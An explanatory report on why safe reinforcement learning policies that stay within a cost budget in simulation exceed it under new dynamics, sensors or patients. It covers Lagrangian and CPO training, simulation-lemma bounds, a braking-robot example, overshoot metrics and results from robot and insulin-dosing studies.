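# Why Safe Reinforcement Learning Policies Break Their Constraints in New Environments and on Real Robots

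## What is a cost budget, and what can change between training and use?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for doing its task, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent also incurs a numerical cost whenever it does something harmful, such as hitting an obstacle or driving too fast. Training has to keep the total cost under a fixed limit, called the cost budget.

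Most of this training happens in simulators, where a collision damages nothing. The trained agent is then used on a physical robot, in a building with a different floor plan, or with a patient whose body handles insulin differently. An agent that stayed within its budget in the simulator often exceeds it in the new setting.

### The constrained problem

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a small robot must drive to a goal while avoiding hazards, which are circles marked on the ground. When it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. An episode lasts 1,000 time steps, and every step spent in a hazard costs 1. Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25, so the robot may spend at most 25 steps per episode in hazards, on average. Cost depends on the time spent in hazards,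 so a single entry that lasts 30 steps costs 30. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), published six years later, uses the same budget and episode length.

The state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: here, the robot's position and speed and the places of the goal and the hazards. The action is the command to the motors. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that picks an action given the state, and in current work it is nearly always a neural network. The dynamics, $P$, are the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, so friction, mass and motor strength all belong to $P$. The reward return $J_r$ and the cost return $J_c$ are the expected totals over an episode:

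$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. Ray and colleagues leave it out, which makes $J_c$ a plain count of unsafe steps. With a budget $d$, the task becomes a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP): among all the policies whose cost return $J_c$ is at most $d$, find the one with the highest reward return $J_r$.

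A penalty subtracted from the reward for every unsafe step is hard to set correctly. OpenAI's announcement of the *Safety Gym* benchmark (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is too small, the car earns more by driving recklessly. Ray and colleagues add that too large a fine may leave the agent unable to learn anything, and that no one can work out the right fine before running the training. In a CMDP, the designer instead chooses the acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm finds the fine.

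The budget limits the average total cost per episode, so individual episodes can exceed it. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a policy incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times that budget. Real training runs show the same pattern. In the results of *Saute RL* (2022) for a simulated car driving to goals, one widely used algorithm had a mean cost of 16.75, but its 90% quantile was 53 and its 99% quantile was 73. The budget also doesn't guarantee that any particular action is safe, which motivates the runtime checks in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Stricter constraints can limit the probability of a large total or the cost in each state, but the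 standard constraint limits the expected total.

The expectation also depends on $P$. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for moving policies from simulators to robots, marks this dependence by writing the dynamics as a subscript on the cost return. A network with fixed weights has different cost returns on dry and wet floors. Whether a policy is within budget therefore depends on both the policy and the environment, and the CMDP as written covers only one environment.

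### How training enforces the budget

The commonest method adjusts the fine as it goes. It replaces the constrained problem with a single quantity,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

in which $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of one unit of cost. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average the rewards and the costs.
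2. Adjust the network so that reward minus $\lambda$ times cost goes up.
3. Compare the measured cost return with the budget, and set $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

Suppose the robot averages 65 unsafe steps and $\eta$ is 0.01. The penalty per unsafe step rises by 0.4, so the policy has less reason to cut through hazards. Once the average drops below the budget of 25, the penalty starts to fall, and the policy can take a little more risk for reward. For the simpler Safety Gym robots, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps and ten million steps in all, or about 330 iterations.

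The multiplier lags because it adds up past violations. By the time it is high enough to bring the cost down, it is often too high, so the cost return swings around the budget. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as a familiar problem with integral control in engineering. They added a term that reacts to the current violation and another that reacts to how fast the cost is changing. Later results disagree about how much this helps. On the vision-based benchmark *HASARD* (2025), the ordinary Lagrangian method stayed close to the limit but fluctuated too much to satisfy it consistently, while the Stooke version did satisfy it. *Saute RL* reports no significant difference between the Stooke update and an ordinary one, even after extensive tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian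 Methods* (2026) is a more recent attempt to reduce the oscillation. With neural networks, no Lagrangian method guarantees that the final policy meets even the average constraint in its training environment.

The main alternative is constrained policy optimization (CPO), from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. CPO has no price that drifts from one update to the next. At each update it solves a small constrained problem from scratch: among the policies close to the current one, find the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is within the budget. "Close" means that the average divergence between the two policies' choices of action is at most some $\delta$. The predictions come from episodes that the current policy has just run, and they hold well only nearby, which is why the step has to be small. Achiam and colleagues proved a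 limit on how far one update can overshoot:

$$J_c(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy, rather than the old one, chooses a single action. The extra term can make the guarantee very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost return cannot exceed 100 under any policy. Even an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 makes the extra term about 140, so the bound gives no information.

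In practice, CPO was worse than the simpler Lagrangian method at staying within the budget on Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues ran both on 18 tasks and expressed each algorithm's excess over the budget as a fraction of the excess of PPO, a standard algorithm with no constraint. The fraction was 0.593 for CPO, and 0.026 and 0.018 for the two Lagrangian methods tested. The Lagrangian methods gave up much more reward to reduce their violations, keeping 24% and 33% of PPO's return, compared with 78% for CPO. Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors on tasks harder than those in the 2017 paper. They used three random seeds and tuned the algorithms by hand, so the exact ratios are less reliable than the ordering.

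Both methods measure cost only in the training environment. The multiplier is no longer used after training, and the network that runs on the robot usually doesn't compare the cost it accumulates with $d$.

### What can change after training

A distribution shift is any difference between training conditions and conditions of use. For constrained policies, it helps to group these differences by where they arise.

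**Dynamics** can change, so that the same action in the same state leads somewhere else. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of why simulated and physical robots behave differently, lists wrong values for friction and mass, parts that wear, motors that respond late, and batteries. Simulators rarely include the battery. Motor torque scales with voltage, and voltage drops under load, so a robot that accelerates hard gets less torque than it did in training. For the robot among the hazards, lower friction might lengthen the stopping distance and add a few steps inside a circle at each approach. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, studied this failure by changing physical properties of simulated machines, such as the mass of a pole on a cart or the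 length of a walker's thigh. They argued that meeting a constraint in the unaltered simulator is not enough when the real system will differ from it in unknown ways.

The dynamics can also be biological. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained agents in a simulator to recommend insulin doses and meals to people with diabetes. Here $P$ is the patient's metabolism. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on others with different insulin sensitivity and absorption rates. The agent has no sensor for either quantity.

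**Observations.** The world behaves as before, but the agent's sensor readings change. Many simulators add sensor noise drawn from a bell curve of fixed width. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that real noise depends on the state and persists over time, and that depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects, which is a problem if the agent incurs a cost for touching them. If a lidar overestimated distances by ten centimetres, every hazard boundary would appear ten centimetres too far away.

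**Layout and appearance.** Hazards can move, increase in number or look different. In a grid-world test from *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent learns a route through a map with a clear middle and then meets obstacles placed across that route. Training used a single map, so even one freed cell counts as a major shift in that test. Safety Gym rearranges the objects at the start of every training episode, so a new arrangement drawn in the same way is not a shift, but moving from its level 1 tasks to the denser level 2 tasks is. For a policy that relies on camera images, new lighting or floor texture can matter as much as a moved obstacle.

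**Episode length.** Kwon and colleagues trained on one simulated day and tested on seven, to see whether errors would accumulate. When cost is summed over an episode, a robot that spends 25 steps in hazards per 1,000 will spend 175 in 7,000 without behaving any worse. A fair comparison rescales the budget or uses cost per step, which is 0.025 in the Safety Gym setting. Any increase that remains after this correction is real deterioration, which can happen when the agent reaches states that never occurred in shorter episodes. Kwon and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring policies with clinical measures such as the percentage of time that blood glucose stays in its target range.

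### From simulator to machine

Moving a policy from a simulator to hardware usually brings several of these changes at once. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a simulator and the physical system it represents. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the reality gap and distinguish it from the performance gap, the absolute difference between a policy's return in simulation and in reality. The distinction matters because a policy can tolerate a large mismatch in some parts of the physics and fail on a small one in others. Training can even widen the performance gap, since a policy may get its simulated return by exploiting errors in the simulator.

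The absolute difference between the cost return in simulation and on the robot is the wrong measure for a budget, because it ignores whether the cost rose or fell. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost return in simulation is 24. A change of 14 on the robot could lower the return to 10, which is within the limit, or raise it to 38, which is 13 over.

Zero-shot transfer means using a policy in a new environment without further training there. This makes safety harder because the policy must stay within budget from its first episode, before anyone has measured its cost on the real system. For this reason, As and colleagues adopt zero-shot transfer. Their policies learn only in simulation and must still meet the constraint under the unknown real dynamics. Researchers try to prepare policies for this by training them across many randomized simulators (domain randomization) or by requiring the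 budget to hold under all dynamics in a given set (a robust CMDP).

Trials on hardware are slow and few, so much of the evidence comes from sim-to-sim tests, in which a second, altered simulator stands in for the real system. The experimenter can change one parameter at a time and run enough episodes to estimate the average. But these tests cover only the changes the experimenter chose. Testing a policy with a heavier pole, for example, doesn't show whether it can handle a loose cable. The race-car test by As and colleagues partly addresses this weakness, because the training simulator leaves out physical effects that the test simulator includes.

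### A right cost in a changed world

Constrained training can also fail because the cost function is wrong. Ray and colleagues discuss a standing criticism of their approach, which is that a designer who specifies costs by hand may forget to penalize something harmful. For example, the easier version of Safety Gym's goal task includes a fragile vase, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. A policy could smash the vase in every episode and still have a total cost of zero.

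This report is about a different failure, in which the cost function still describes the harm correctly but the policy incurs more of it. As and colleagues study a simulator and a real world that share the same states, actions, reward and cost function, and differ only in the dynamics. When the robot slides into a hazard on the slippery floor, the counter adds 1 for each step it spends there, and the total comes to 38 instead of 24. This failure pushes $J_c$ over $d$. A better specification would fix the vase example, where $J_c$ stays under $d$ while the damage mounts, but it would not reduce how far the robot slides.

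A simulator computes exactly when two bodies touch, and Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated rewards often rely on such information, which a physical robot may have no sensor to supply. Costs have the same problem, since a robot that cannot detect a light scrape will undercount its violations. Experimenters therefore need to measure cost independently of the policy's sensors. Otherwise, a sensor fault can both cause a violation and hide it.

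## Why does a policy that meets its budget in training exceed it under new dynamics?

On the slippery floor, the robot's cost return rose by 14, from 24 to 38, exceeding its budget of 25. With the same rise, a policy that averaged 11 unsafe steps in training would have stayed within the budget. Policies fail in this way because training tends to leave them with very little slack, which is the budget minus the cost return, and because a modest change in the dynamics can add a lot of cost.

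### The best policy uses the whole budget

Suppose the robot can reach its goals sooner by cutting across the edges of hazards. Each shortcut increases both reward and cost. A CMDP maximizes only reward, subject to the cost budget, so the best policy keeps taking shortcuts until it has used up the budget.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, gave this argument a definition and a proof. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy within the budget. A policy $\pi$ is tempting if it earns more:

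$$J_r(\pi) > J_r(\pi^*).$$

A tempting policy earns more reward than the best policy within the budget, so it must exceed the budget. In one simulated task, a robot earns reward for running fast but incurs cost above a speed limit. In another, the robot earns reward for following a circle that is larger than the region it may enter. If a problem has no tempting policies, the constraint makes no difference, and ordinary reinforcement learning can solve it.

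For problems that do have tempting policies, Liu and colleagues proved that the best policy's cost return equals the budget: $J_c(\pi^*) = d$. The proof supposes the opposite and finds a contradiction. Say the budget is 25, and the supposed best policy has a cost return of 15 and reaches 20 goals per episode. A reckless policy has a cost return of 65 and reaches 30. Now build a third policy that tosses a weighted coin at the start of each episode and follows the reckless policy with probability

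$$\alpha = \frac{d - J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_{\text{reckless}}) - J_c(\pi^*)} = \frac{25 - 15}{65 - 15} = 0.2.$$

The mixed policy has a cost return of $0.8 \times 15 + 0.2 \times 65 = 25$, which is within the budget, and reaches $0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 30 = 22$ goals, more than the supposed best policy. So a policy that leaves budget unused can't be the best.

The coin-tossing policy has to remember the toss for the whole episode, but an ordinary policy looks only at the current state. Liu and colleagues therefore proved the result for policies that also store an indicator. They add that the indicator is often unnecessary, since in most environments ordinary policies can achieve every cost return between those of the cautious and reckless policies. The equality, like the budget, holds only in expectation. In the example, four in five episodes have an average cost of 15, and one in five has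 an average cost of 65.

Trained networks are also rarely exactly optimal. The proof shows that reward pushes a policy toward the cost limit, but some training runs stop well short of it. Several of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained had costs close to zero under normal conditions.

When a policy's cost return in training is right at the budget, new dynamics can cause violations even if they leave its average cost return unchanged. Suppose the budget and the policy's cost return are both 25, and a new floor is equally likely to raise the cost return by 10 or lower it by 10. The average over floors is still 25, but the policy exceeds the budget by 10 on half of them. Reward has no such threshold, so a gain on one floor can make up for a loss on another.

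### Small errors in the dynamics add up

A simulator that slightly misjudges where the robot will be after one step starts its next prediction from the wrong place. A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far the totals can drift apart. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, state it for costs. If $J_c$ is a policy's cost return in the real system and $\tilde J_c$ is the same policy's cost return in the simulator, then

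$$|J_c - \tilde J_c| \;\le\; \frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(e_0 + \frac{\gamma\, e_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $c_{\max}$ is the largest possible cost of one step. The errors $e_0$ and $e_T$ are total variation distances. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The error $e_0$ compares the starting states, and $e_T$ compares the predicted next states, averaged over the situations the policy meets in the simulator, with early steps counting more.

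Take $c_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, identical starting states and $e_T = 0.01$. The bound is

$$\frac{1}{0.01}\left(0 + \frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.01}\right) = 99.$$

The maximum possible cost is 100, so even if the simulator misplaces only 1% of the probability, the bound can't rule out that a policy with no cost in simulation is unsafe almost all the time in reality. The bound is so large because $1-\gamma$ appears twice in the denominator. A single wrong step can lead to a state with up to 100 units of future cost, so a 1% error can add as much as 1 unit of expected cost. After discounting, this can happen at the equivalent of 99 steps.

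This is a worst case. One way to reach it is to put all the error into the first step. Suppose the robot always drives safely off a ramp in the simulator and never incurs a cost, but in reality always slides into a pit that it can't leave. The total variation distance is 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards. Since the first step carries 1% of the weight in the average, $e_T = 0.01$. The real cost return is exactly 99.

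That example has one gross error. When the simulator is slightly wrong everywhere, the bound is too pessimistic, as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed. The usual proof treats each step as if a fresh 1% of the probability went wrong, and after 100 steps it has counted more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead followed the share of probability on which the simulator and reality still agree, which is at least $0.99^t$ after $t$ steps. If the error is at most $e$ at every state, and each step costs between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is

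$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-e)} \approx 100 - 50.3 = 49.7$$

for $e = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. They proved that nothing smaller will do, using an example with two states. In terms of cost, the simulated robot stays on safe floor forever, while the real one has a 1% chance at each step of slipping into a hazard it can't leave. After 69 steps, it has slipped in half the episodes.

Most hazards are easier to leave than that. The exact formula behind the bound, which Tangri and Calliess also give, weights each error by how much it changes the expected future cost. If no two states differ by more than 10 in expected future cost, the same 1% error adds at most $99 \times 0.01 \times 10 = 9.9$. That is still about four times a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000, which comes to about 2.5 after discounting if the unsafe steps are spread evenly.

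Total variation also ignores how far apart two states are, which limits its use in robotics. If two deterministic simulators place the robot one millimetre apart, their total variation distance is 1, the same as if they placed it a metre apart. The bound used by As and colleagues avoids this problem because it depends on the distance between predicted states.

Errors in the dynamics are hard to catch in training because the cost is computed from the simulated path. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) shows this effect in isolation, using a planner, which searches for a good sequence of actions, instead of a trained policy. The planner has to reach a goal without touching a disk or leaving a square workspace. When its estimates of the distance to the constraints were noisy or shifted, it avoided safe areas and stopped short of the goal. When its model of the dynamics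 was wrong, it planned a safe arc around the disk, but the path it followed clipped the disk and sometimes left the workspace. The test covers one simple environment with five random seeds. A policy trained in a simulator has the same weakness, since it incurs cost only for the hazards it enters there.

One possible defence is to train with a stricter budget $\tilde d$ than the real budget $d$. Tangri and Calliess prove that the real slack is then at least $d - \tilde d$ minus the bound on the cost gap, apart from a small correction for cutting episodes off at a fixed length. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the general bound, a margin of 1 unit of discounted cost is guaranteed to be enough only if $e_T$ is below about 0.0001. A smaller margin may well be enough in practice, but ordinary training isn't designed to leave one.

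### The penalty fades once the budget is met

In Lagrangian training, the multiplier $\lambda$ falls whenever the cost return is below the budget. If the cost return is 20, the budget is 25 and the step size is 0.01, each update lowers $\lambda$ by 0.05, so $\lambda$ drops from 0.4 to zero in eight updates. Training then maximizes reward alone. A policy with a cost return of 5 and one with a cost return of 24 rank equally if they earn the same reward, and the riskier one ranks higher if it earns slightly more.

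If taking more risk still increases reward, the cost return rises back toward the budget, and if training converges, the penalty settles at the value that holds the cost return there. If more risk no longer increases reward, the multiplier $\lambda$ stays at zero, and the cost return stays below the budget by whatever margin the policy's route happens to leave. The multiplier doesn't push the cost return further below the budget in either case.

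A better update rule doesn't change this. Stooke and colleagues' controller still targets the limit $d$, so reducing oscillation brings the cost return closer to it.

Mankowitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker, recorded the multiplier $\lambda$ during training, and then tested the walker with different thigh lengths. Two of their algorithms checked the constraint only in the nominal model, the single unaltered simulator. Both learned to satisfy it there, and $\lambda$ quickly fell to zero, but both did poorly on the constraint when the thigh length changed. This happened even though one of them had been trained for high reward under altered dynamics.

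Two other algorithms updated $\lambda$ using the highest estimated cost across several altered simulators. Their multipliers stayed above zero even though the walker already satisfied the constraint in the nominal model. Its cost ended up well below the limit, and it also satisfied the constraint at the new thigh length. The comparison fits the explanation, but it covers only one task, and it doesn't isolate the multiplier's effect because these algorithms also used worst-case estimates of future cost to update the policy.

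### A robot that brakes too late

A small calculation shows how a policy with no cost at all in training can exceed its budget. A robot drives towards a hazard at 2 m/s and brakes as hard as its tyres allow. Its stopping distance is

$$s = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction and $g$ is 9.81 m/s². With $\mu = 0.8$, as in the simulator, the robot stops in 0.255 m. With $\mu = 0.6$, it needs 0.340 m. If it learned to start braking at the point that leaves it 5 cm short of the hazard, it now ends up 3.5 cm inside.

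Suppose the controller takes 50 steps per second, so an episode of 1,000 steps lasts 20 seconds. The robot takes about 0.11 seconds to cover the last 3.5 cm and, if it reverses as hard as it can, another 0.11 seconds to get out. Each stop therefore adds about 11 unsafe steps, and three stops in an episode add 33, which exceeds the budget of 25. The same three stops added none in training. The robot loses about 0.2 seconds at each stop, or 3% of the episode in total, so it still completes nearly as much of its task.

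In training, this robot used none of its 25-unit cost budget, but it stopped only 5 cm from the hazard. Because cost begins at the hazard's edge, stopping 5 cm short and stopping 50 cm short both incur zero cost, so training doesn't reward the wider gap. Had the robot approached 5% slower, at 1.89 m/s, and braked from the same point, it would have stopped at the edge even on the slippery floor. But driving slower reduces reward slightly without reducing the training cost, so training favors the faster approach. If a policy had already used its whole budget elsewhere in the episode, the same three stops on the slippery floor would raise its cost return from 25 to 58.

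Task performance doesn't always hold up as well as it does here. When Mankowitz and colleagues tested fixed policies while gradually changing the physics of the simulated machines, the reward return fell as the overshoot (the excess over the budget) grew. A pole that is too heavy to balance makes the policy fail the task and break the constraint, while a longer stopping distance mostly affects the constraint.

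### When a shift does no harm

The braking robot still stops outside the hazard and incurs no cost until friction drops to about $\mu = 0.67$. More friction than in training makes it safer. At $\mu = 0.9$, it stops 7.8 cm short of the hazard instead of 5 cm. Tangri and Calliess point out more generally that the gap between simulator and reality uses up slack only when the simulator is optimistic, meaning that the real cost return is higher than the simulated one.

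The location of an error in the simulated dynamics matters more than its size. An icy patch in a corner the policy never visits adds nothing to its cost return. A drift of a few centimetres in the middle of an open floor also adds nothing if the expected future cost is the same with and without the drift. Errors can also cancel when the simulator overstates the danger at one hazard and understates it at another.

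Cost can even fall because the policy has become worse at its task. A robot with weak motors reaches fewer goals and so meets fewer hazards on the way. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they corrupted their agents' observations. The corruption designed to change the agents' actions the most reduced reward but often didn't raise cost, probably because the agents no longer got near the dangerous areas. In such cases, a lower cost return is poor evidence of safety, since repairing the motors would bring the risk back.

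Training favors policies whose unsafe steps the simulator undercounts, because it selects policies by their simulated count. This can happen even if the simulator's errors are random and make the count too low about as often as too high. Suppose two equally fast routes would each involve 30 unsafe steps on the real floor, but the simulator predicts 20 for one and 40 for the other. With a budget of 25, training keeps the first route and rejects the second. The simulator's errors average zero across the two routes, but the robot takes the route with the low prediction and exceeds its budget by 5 steps.

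## How is the failure measured, and how large is it?

The robot that braked too late on the slippery floor had a cost return of 33, against a budget of 25 and a cost of zero in training. An experimenter could report an overshoot of 8, a cost of 1.32 times the budget, or a rise of 33 since training. All three are correct, but the choice of measure can change how policies rank.

### Scoring a violation

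Overshoot is the amount by which the cost return exceeds the budget, and zero if it doesn't:

$$\psi = \max(0,\ J_c - d).$$

Every policy within the budget has zero overshoot, however little slack it has left.

Dividing the cost return by the budget puts tasks with different units on one scale, with 1 as the limit. The ratio is hard to interpret when budgets are small. Exceeding the budget by five unsafe steps gives a ratio of 1.2 if the budget is 25, but 6 if the budget is 1.

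To rank policies by a single number, Mankowitz and colleagues used the penalized return,

$$R_{\text{penalized}} = J_r - 1000\,\psi.$$

In these tasks, the reward return is at most 1,000 and the cost is an average per step, so an overshoot of 0.1 lowers the penalized return by 100 points. This again requires choosing how heavily to penalize violations. A policy that earns 900 with an overshoot of 0.2 scores 700, which beats a policy that earns 650 and never exceeds its budget. Anyone who treats the budget as a real limit would choose the second policy, so the penalized return is only useful alongside the overshoot.

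Experimenters can also estimate how likely an algorithm is to produce an unsafe policy. They train it several times from different random seeds and calculate the share of the resulting policies that exceed the budget. The benchmark *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measure, the percentage of environments in which each algorithm's cost stayed below 25.

The generalization gap is the change in a metric between the training environment and unseen ones. It measures how much a policy deteriorated, not whether it is safe, so a policy that far exceeded its constraint limit in training can still have a gap of zero.

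### What an average can hide

Suppose two policies have a budget of 25, and an experimenter tests each of them on five floors:

| | Cost return on each floor | Mean cost return | Mean overshoot | Floors over budget | Highest cost / budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 8, 10, 12, 20, 60 | 22 | 7 | 1 of 5 | 2.4 |
| Policy B | 27, 27, 27, 27, 27 | 27 | 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.08 |

Policy A exceeds its cost budget on the fifth floor, where it spends 60 steps per episode in hazards. Its low costs on the other four floors bring the mean within the budget, so the policy would appear safe in a report that gave only the mean, even though it endangers people on the fifth floor.

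Computing the overshoot on each floor and then averaging gives Policy A an overshoot of 7, while averaging the costs before computing the overshoot gives zero. The first method is correct because each floor is a separate environment in which the budget should hold. The overshoot should also be computed separately for each training run, because if one run produces a policy with a cost of 10 and another produces a policy with a cost of 40, the average of 25 describes neither policy.

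Even the mean overshoot and the share over budget rank these two policies differently. Policy B slightly exceeds its budget on every floor, and training with a budget 8% stricter might have prevented this. Policy A stays within budget on most floors but is dangerous on one. Which policy is worse depends on how harm grows with cost, which the CMDP doesn't specify.

Overshoot is also biased upward, because it includes measurement errors that push the cost above the budget but not those that push it below. Tomilin and colleagues average the cost over 128 evaluation episodes. If the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 40, that average has a standard error of about 3.5. A policy whose true cost is exactly at the budget of 25 would then show an average overshoot of 1.4 and appear over budget in half of all such tests. With only ten episodes, the average overshoot would be about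 5. Constrained training tends to leave policies close to the budget, so it takes many test episodes to distinguish a small overshoot from measurement error.

### Changing the physics under a fixed policy

In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had investigated how a mismatch between training and test dynamics affects an agent's ability to satisfy constraints. They checked that the problem existed before comparing their robust training method with others.

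They trained a constrained version of D4PG, an algorithm for continuous control, on ten tasks with three simulated machines. These were a cart that must swing a pole upright without letting the pole move too fast near the top, a two-legged walker with a limit on its joint speed, and a four-legged robot whose joints had to stay within a range of angles. The agent learned to do every task and to satisfy the constraint on average. They then froze the policy, changed one physical property in steps, and measured the reward and the overshoot at each step.

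As the changes grew, the overshoot rose and the reward fell. Mankowitz and colleagues report the same pattern across many settings, but they published the results of this test as a set of curves for each task, with no summary figure.

Their later comparison of algorithms covers six tasks, each with nine or ten altered versions that the agents never trained on, and five training runs per algorithm. Averaged over these versions, constrained D4PG had a reward return of 673 and an overshoot of 0.18, while a second constrained algorithm, based on DMPO, had a return of 599 and an overshoot of 0.19. If each unsafe step counts as 1, an overshoot of 0.18 means 180 more unsafe steps than the limit allows in an episode of 1,000 steps.

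The budgets on these tasks were 0.115 for the cart, 0.1 for the walker and 0.7 for the four-legged robot. They average about 0.21 over the six tasks, so the average overshoot was nearly as large as the average budget. Because the maximum cost is 1 per step, the overshoot can't exceed 0.3 on the four-legged robot but could reach 0.9 on the walker, so the walker can affect the average more. Dividing each overshoot by its budget before averaging would have given the walker even more weight.

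The size of the result also depends on how far the experimenters changed the physics. They raised the pole's mass to as much as eight times its original value, and the damping on the cart's slider from 0.001 in the unaltered simulator to between 1.0 and 2.6 in the tests. The four-legged robot trained with shins of length 0.25 and was tested with shins of at least 0.85, a difference that wear would not produce in a real machine. The walker's thighs changed less, becoming 7% to 34% shorter. Mankowitz and colleagues chose the ranges by hand, which they describe as common practice, so 0.18 is an average over their choices and not an estimate of what would happen on a real machine. The direction of the curves should carry over, however.

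### One patient in training, nine in testing

Kwon and colleagues' diabetes experiments are more useful for judging the size of the gap because they give figures for eight algorithms under the same shift. These include CPO and several Lagrangian methods. Two others, PCPO and CUP, project each update back towards the constraint, and CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost.

The simulated patients come in three age groups (children, adolescents and adults) of ten each. Kwon and colleagues modelled three conditions: type 1 diabetes, type 2 with an insulin pump, and type 2 without one. For each combination of age and condition, they trained a policy on patient 1 and tested it on patients 2 to 10 with no further training. That makes nine policies per algorithm, and they repeated everything with three random seeds. Patients within a group differ widely. The children, for example,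 weigh between 24 and 46 kg.

Two clinical measures score the results. Time in range is the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The risk index averages a score that is near zero at about 112 mg/dL and grows in both directions:

$$r = 10\,f(G)^2, \qquad f(G) = 1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084} - 5.381\big),$$

where $G$ is the glucose level. Low glucose is the more urgent danger, and the formula reflects this. A level of 50, which is 20 below the range, scores about 22, while a level of 200, which is 20 above it, scores about 12.

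| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, unseen patients (%) | Change (points) | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | −10.6 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −11.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | −12.7 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | −10.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPOLag | 85.3 | 75.2 | −10.1 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
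| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | −8.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPOLag | 82.8 | 74.4 | −8.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | +2.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Kwon and colleagues treat a time in range above 80% and a risk index below 5 as safe. Excluding PCPO, all seven algorithms met both thresholds on the training patient and missed both on the unseen patients. Their time in range fell by 8.4 to 12.7 percentage points, with an average of 10.4. The average drop adds about two and a half hours a day with glucose too high or too low. When time in range fell from 88% to 75%, the time spent out of range doubled.

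PCPO has the best generalization gap in the table but by far the worst policy. It kept the patient it trained on in range only 37% of the time, which Kwon and colleagues class as a failure of training. Because the policy had learned little about that patient, its performance had little room to fall when the patient changed.

Among unseen patients with type 1 diabetes, low-glucose events were more frequent than high-glucose events for each of the other seven algorithms. For PPOLag, the figures were 13.3% and 2.0%. This happened even though the simulator rejects any recommended insulin dose when the glucose sensor reads below 70. Insulin acts with a delay, so a dose the simulator accepts at 110 can still cause a low an hour later in a patient who is more sensitive to insulin than patient 1. Kwon and colleagues also tested a runtime filter that forecasts such lows, and it recovered part of the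 loss for most algorithms.

#### How much of the gap comes from the design

Training on one patient is a severe test because nothing in training steers the policy toward doses that are also safe for other patients. Kwon and colleagues used one patient because data on individual patients is scarce in practice. Their result applies to a controller tuned to one person and then used on another. It doesn't show how the same algorithms would have done after training on five or fifty patients.

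Patient 1 may also be easier to control than some of the others. If patient 7's glucose swings widely under any treatment, even a policy trained on patient 7 might reach only 78%, and part of the gap would not be due to poor generalization. Training and testing a policy on the same patient, for each patient, would settle this by showing the best result to expect from each, but the table doesn't include that comparison. Still, seven algorithms with quite different update rules ended up within four points of one another on the unseen patients, so the failure is unlikely to be specific to any one of them.

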